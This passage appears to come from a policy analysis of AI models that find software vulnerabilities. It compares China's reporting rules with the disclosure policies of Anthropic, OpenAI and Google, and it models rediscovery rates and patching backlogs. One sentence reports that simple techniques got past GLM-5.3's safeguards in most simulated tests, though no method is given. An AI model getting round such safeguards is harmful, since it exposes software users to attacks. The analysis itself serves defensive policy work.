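If a model can do part of the work of somebody as productive as Yuki Chen, a company or an agency loses less when one such researcher resigns. The state also has less need to identify exceptional students, though it still needs people who can choose targets and judge a model's results. China's contests and reporting rule did not create this advantage, and criminals, foreign agencies and defenders benefit as well because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

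### The case for code, computing power and better models

AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of models getting better at programming and working autonomously, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer gains more from improving the whole model than from collecting secret exploits.

Models perform better with more computing power. AISI tested seven models on two earlier ranges and found that giving a model ten times as many tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, improved its performance by up to 59 percent, with no special skill needed from the operator. Better software around the model also helps. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that a good harness, which gives a model tools and organises its work, removed most of the difference between open-weight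 models and Anthropic's Opus.

Chinese developers may also have learned from American models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of two American models, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on their outputs, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Distillation would not explain everything, since GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6 on ten hacking scenarios with non-public flaws, according to *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*.

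GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that specialised practice matters. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), yet it solved 105 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Further training, including the practice on cyber tasks, must account for much of that gain. But Z.ai credits environments that its own agents built, so the result does not show that state contests are needed.

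Chinese models seem to be further behind the American leaders in hacking than in other work. If contest data gave their developers a large advantage, the gap in hacking should be smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall gap of four months in May 2026, compared with six to seven months for cyber ability in October. The dates and tests differ, and neither figure would include a secret government model, but the models that outsiders can test show no sign of an advantage.

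Computing power may limit China more than training data does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 at about 10 percent, and the United States' at 72 percent. A Chinese agency that already has a good model would probably gain more from chips to run it for longer than from a few hundred contest exploits to train it on.

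## Who is told first when an AI finds a flaw

Zhipu's and Anthropic's models have searched some of the same open-source software, including the Linux kernel, so both could find the same flaw within weeks of each other. Suppose both find an error in a free library that volunteers outside China maintain and thousands of products use to open image files. The table shows who would learn of the error.

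| Step | Found by Zhipu's model | Found by Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the error | Zhipu, or a company or university laboratory working with it | Anthropic |
| Someone checks it | The same organisations | Anthropic or one of six outside security firms |
| A government hears of it | MIIT within two days on a broad reading of the RMSV, possibly nobody on a narrow one | Nobody, unless Anthropic chooses to tell one |
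| The maintainers hear of it | When Zhipu tells them, which Chinese law allows | When Anthropic gets to it in its queue |
| Companies using the library hear of it | When the maintainers warn them; Chinese vendors must then tell MIIT | The same |
| The public hears of it | After a fix, with narrow exceptions | After a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first |

### A flaw found in China

Zhipu is in much the same position as Alibaba was with Log4j. It did not make the library, so on the narrow reading of the RMSV it may tell the maintainers and has no duty to tell MIIT. But if its chatbot uses the library to open users' pictures, the flaw is also in Zhipu's own product, and Zhipu must report it to MIIT.

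Under the broader readings by Yin and colleagues and by Cary and Del Rosso, Zhipu would have to report the flaw simply because it uses the library. An AI company runs a great deal of open-source software, so it would have to report many of the flaws its model finds.

Yin and colleagues' 2026 account of these duties does not distinguish between flaws found by people and flaws found by AI systems. The government has already confirmed 105 of the flaws that Qihoo 360 attributed to its AI model in June 2026. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a vendor must report a flaw before confirming it. AI makes this question more important because a vendor that runs a model over its own code may have thousands of unconfirmed findings after a weekend.

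Zhipu presents its 2,436 findings as ordinary coordinated disclosure. noze read the company's public register on 18 August 2026 and found 2,383 of them still under embargo, with their details hidden from the public. Outside organisations had submitted most of the findings, including 1,364 from the security company Clouditera, 537 from laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities, and 205 from the security company NSFOCUS. A submitter that also supplies the MSS's database would have a yearly quota to fill there, and the published quotas do not exclude flaws found by a model.

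Some flaws found with Chinese AI do reach people who can fix them. Two advisories in GCVE's public vulnerability catalogue credit Tsinghua researchers "using GLM-5.1 from Z.ai", and Broadcom, which owns VMware, thanks some of the same people for reporting a flaw. Neither noze nor Axios reports whether Zhipu or its partners also told MIIT.

The RMSV's limits on publication make it hard for a Chinese company to copy Anthropic's policy of publishing after a deadline. If the library's volunteers never answer, Zhipu can't lawfully pressure them by setting a publication date.

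The ban on telling foreigners also makes joint research risky. On 30 November, researchers at universities in Finland and China reported 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technology meant to protect data against future computers. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find them, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The Chinese researchers may have broken the rule if they sent the flaws to their Finnish colleagues before the vendors had received and published them.

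None of these policies covers somebody abroad who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it privately, and that person can tell the vendor, a broker or nobody about a flaw the model finds. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but their result fits the general problem that users can modify any open model.

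### A flaw found in the United States

In the United States, company policy determines what happens to the image-library flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source products only where Anthropic has permission to test them.

A finding first joins a queue, then one of the outside firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports directly, without this independent check. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the details. The string reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Anthropic's public list had 7,349 fingerprints by 2 November 2026.

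Two weeks later, the company shortened its deadlines. The figures in the table come from Zorz (2026), *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

| | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Call to an outside coordinator if the maintainer is silent | 30 days | 15 days |
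| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days, and Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and internet protocols. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. This exception could be large, because Anthropic has sent 63 percent of its reports so far without having an outside firm check them, though its own staff may have reviewed some.

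Anthropic has been slow to enforce its existing disclosure deadlines. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings still unpublished after the 90-day limit, with another 168 due within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were overdue, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days.

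OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed date for publishing a flaw, and OpenAI usually publishes only if the vendor agrees. It reserves the right to tell CISA and similar bodies in other countries without the vendor's consent, or instead of telling the vendor. A government could therefore hear of a flaw before the people who can fix it. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the faulty product itself, which gives it a chance to protect its own systems early.

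Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, helped make the 90-day deadline standard. The deadline caused a quarrel with Microsoft in 2015, when Google published a flaw under its policy, according to Tech Brew. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing, about a week after each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Google said it would try the same with its AI agent Big Sleep. These announcements give users an early warning, but attackers can also use them to choose which products to search with their own models.

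Chinese officials may still hear of a flaw that an American model found. If the image library's maintainers warn the companies that build on it a week before releasing a patch, any Chinese vendor among them must tell MIIT within two days, so the ministry would know about the flaw at least five days before the patch is released.

### Mythos and the government's early access

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that run important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan, according to Quartz (2026). A vendor that uses Mythos on its own code is the first to learn of each flaw the model finds and can start on the patch the same day. The aim was to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues say that head start ended when GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later.

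They put the early results at more than 10,000 flaws. By July the total had passed 100,000, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters report. That is more than 800 a day, though the summary doesn't give the number confirmed by people.

If Glasswing partners that do business in China followed the broadest reading of the RMSV, they would have to send MIIT every one of these many flaws that affects their products. Cary already suspects that the largest American companies report as little as possible, and the number of flaws gives them another reason to do so. Full reporting would also give MIIT's staff more reports than they could easily read.

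Confidentiality was a weakness of Glasswing. The partners had initially asked for secrecy, and their agreements limited what they could share. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that contracts should not stop anybody from warning others about urgent risks. His point matters most for shared components, because a bank that found the image-library flaw could protect its own copy while every other user remained exposed. Anthropic loosened the terms in May. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access, but Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts still see repair as the bottleneck.

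The US government also had access to Mythos, and by May the Pentagon was using it to find and patch flaws across government systems, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The stated purpose is defensive, but the Pentagon includes the NSA and Cyber Command, and a team that searches government computers for flaws will find some in commercial products that foreign governments also use. Those flaws should go to the VEP's review board, which disclosed only 39 in fiscal year 2023 and would need a much faster procedure to handle hundreds a week.

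An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can use leading models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Unlike China's rule, this gives officials a model rather than a list of the flaws it has found, but they could use the model to search for flaws themselves. An agency that found flaws at the same rate as the average Glasswing partner would find about 500 in 30 days. The true number would probably be lower, because many partners were searching code that an agency doesn't have.

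Whether testers may do this is unknown. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A simple safeguard would be to require testers to report any flaw they find during early access straight to the vendor. Without that requirement, foreign customers have some reason to worry about American pre-release testing, much as American customers worry about MIIT.

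### Finding outruns checking and patching

Anthropic's own figures for open-source software, as of 2 November 2026, show where findings get stuck.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

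Outside firms have checked only one in six candidates, and maintainers have patched one in eight of the flaws reported to them. If all 629 patches came in the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 would take about four years. It should take less time than that, because many reports are too recent to have been patched yet and some won't need a patch.

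Confirmed flaws are piling up at Anthropic as well. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of Anthropic's reports came through those firms, a difference of about 4,100. Some of those are duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says that many real flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity. It may therefore hold more confirmed flaws than the 1,955 that the MSS's suppliers had to deliver in a year. Anthropic isn't trying to build a stockpile, but someone who broke into its systems could steal the flaws it hasn't yet reported.

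The outside firms' 94 percent confirmation rate makes the reports look easier to handle than they are, because it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, accepted only one of five Mythos findings as a valid flaw, according to the September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules. Five is a tiny sample, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* also records that the company lowered its November totals after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another.

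Maintainers were struggling before most of these reports arrived. In April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for large open-source projects, described processes "bursting at the seams", even with a 90-day limit (Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). The load is also uneven. Anthropic's reports average seven or eight per project, but its public list has 13 catalogue entries for wolfSSL, an encryption library. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 new entries in the main catalogue of flaws this year, well above its original forecast.

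If a small project has two volunteers who can each spare ten hours a week, it has about 85 hours in 30 days. If a real flaw takes eight hours to check, fix and test, the volunteers can handle about ten in that time. False reports reduce that number, and Anthropic is not the only organisation sending them reports.

### Rediscovery at 60 percent a year

Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. The table shows the chance that somebody else has found a secret flaw under the two 2017 estimates, using 20 percent for the higher one, and under a hypothetical increase to 60 percent a year.

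| Time since discovery | 5.7% a year | 20% a year | 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| 90 days | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 1 year | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 years | 11% | 36% | 84% |

If 60 percent of secret flaws stop being secret each year, only 16 percent stay secret for two years, so a stockpile loses value quickly. An agency that wants to keep 100 secret flaws must find or buy about 92 new ones a year, compared with six at the lowest rate. Only 6 percent of chains that need three secret flaws still have all three secret after a year. The agency also has more reason to tell the vendor about a flaw, because it would probably have lost the secret anyway.

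But if an agency hears of a flaw on day 2 and attacks before day 30, there is still only about a 7 percent chance that anyone else has found it. Models can now build an exploit in that time, and users' median time to patch has grown, so the agency can keep attacking slow patchers for weeks after the fix is released. A state that receives a steady flow of fresh reports therefore loses less from faster rediscovery than one that relies on a stockpile. In that respect, AI helps China's system, which collects reports within two days, more than the American practice of buying exploits and keeping them.

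Early reports give an agency less of an advantage if a model can find the same flaws for a few hundred dollars. They would then be most useful for products whose code outsiders can't get, or for flaws that current models miss.

The constant rate of rediscovery is also a simplification. Many finders use the same few models, so rediscoveries probably come in bursts when a better model appears or an open one catches up. A flaw that only Mythos could find in April may have stayed secret until August and then quickly become widely known. An agency that planned around a yearly average rate would keep such a flaw too long.

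### Deadlines and paid repairs

Anthropic's shorter deadlines make sense if maintainers can patch faster. At the 60 percent rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance that someone else finds a flaw before the deadline from 20 to 7 percent. But suppose the two volunteers receive 30 reports at once and fix ten a month. With a 90-day deadline they finish just in time, and other people will have found about four of the flaws before they are patched. With a 30-day deadline, 20 unpatched flaws become public. For this project, the shorter deadline does much more harm than rediscovery would.

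Deadlines could instead depend on how many serious reports a project already has. Vendors would then have an incentive to claim that they were overloaded, and fixed deadlines became common partly because vendors ignored reports. Anthropic tries to avoid overloading projects by agreeing on a pace with each one before it sends a large batch. This moves the queue from the maintainer to Anthropic, where the reports have no deadline and others can rediscover the flaws just as easily. It also doesn't limit what Zhipu, OpenAI or a student with a downloaded model sends to the same volunteers that month. A shared queue for each project, with the most dangerous flaws first, would be better than separate promises from every finder.

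The technology industry has started to build something like that. About 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites on 25 June to give critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to the July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). AI companies also offer their own help. Anthropic, for example, includes a suggested patch with its bug reports where it can, and its free OSS Scanner sends unreviewed findings to projects that opt in (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

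Repairs look cheap enough to suggest that money is not the hardest part. If each repair takes eight hours, Anthropic's 4,458 unpatched reports need about 36,000 hours of work, or 20 people for a year. At $150,000 per person, that would cost $3 million, not much more than the two Pwn2Own events of 2026 paid for 145 flaws. At 40 hours per repair, it would cost $15 million. The hours per repair and the cost per person are guesses.

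Funding can't quickly supply people whom a project trusts to change its code. A newcomer who doesn't know wolfSSL could weaken its encryption while fixing a crash, and a hostile government could offer help as a way to insert a backdoor, so the regular maintainers would still have to review each patch. Paying those maintainers for more of their time is therefore the safer use of the money, though some have other jobs and may not want the extra work. Funded patching is still the most useful proposal here, because it reduces the danger from every finder, including those who ignore all the rules.

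### Who may read a database of flaws

A government that collects reports of software flaws could restrict the technical details to a few people until a patch exists, log every query, and limit how much each account can download. These limits matter more when someone who steals one account could feed thousands of reports to a model that writes exploits.

China's system shows how far access to reported flaws can spread. Cary and Del Rosso found that 17 of the 26 companies that CNCERT/CC graded as technical supporters in its 2020 report also supplied flaws to the MSS's database. CNCERT/CC also has incident-response agreements with at least 31 foreign counterparts, though it is unclear whether it collects or shares flaws through them.

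Strict limits would also shut out security companies that could block attacks before a patch is released. After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft kept some partners in its programme but stopped giving them working exploit code. A database could similarly give most defenders a detection rule and give only the vendor the steps to trigger the flaw. A skilled attacker might still work out the flaw from the rule, but doing so would take effort.

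Query limits don't help if the agency running the database wants to share the flaws with hackers. One answer is to keep reporting bodies separate from intelligence agencies. In the United States, a proposed amendment to a defence bill would put the main public flaw catalogue under CISA, with a 15-member board, according to the June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). This would strengthen a civilian body's role, but the catalogue mostly covers flaws that are or soon will be public. Taking the VEP's administrative work away from the NSA would be more relevant to secret flaws.

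Formally separating the reporting body from intelligence agencies may achieve little in China. MIIT is already separate from the MSS, yet its reports can reach an MSS office through CNCERT/CC. Even if officials closed that route, the MSS could still demand help under intelligence law. Separation also has a drawback in democracies, because intelligence agencies are often the first to notice that someone is exploiting a flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ partly for this reason. A rule that let intelligence agencies send warnings to the reporting body, but not read its reports of unpatched flaws, would preserve most of the benefit. Independent auditors would have to check the query records, and China is unlikely to admit any whom foreigners would trust.

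### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

The most ambitious idea is for the United States and China to tell vendors about the flaws they find in software that both countries depend on, such as Linux. Each would give up secrets that, at a rediscovery rate of 60 percent, last about 13 months on average, and both would get safer hospitals, banks and power stations.

Neither government could verify that the other was keeping its word. Each could hand over minor flaws and keep the best, and a government that cheated would benefit both from the exploits it kept and from those the other gave up. Anthropic's method of publishing fingerprints would solve only a small part of this problem, because it would let a government prove later when it had learned of a flaw, but not that it had listed every flaw it knew.

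Both governments are therefore unlikely to accept a general duty soon. They could try sharing only the flaws that criminals are already exploiting, since those are no longer secret and delay mainly harms ordinary users. Even then, each side would learn something about what the other can detect.

AI companies could start without a treaty. Zhipu and Anthropic already report flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers who receive reports from both can see when two describe the same flaw. If maintainers published how often that happened and how far apart the reports arrived, governments could replace the assumed 60 percent with a measured rate. The rate would cover only flaws that somebody chose to report, but it would be enough to show whether a flaw in common open-source software still stays secret for years or only for weeks.
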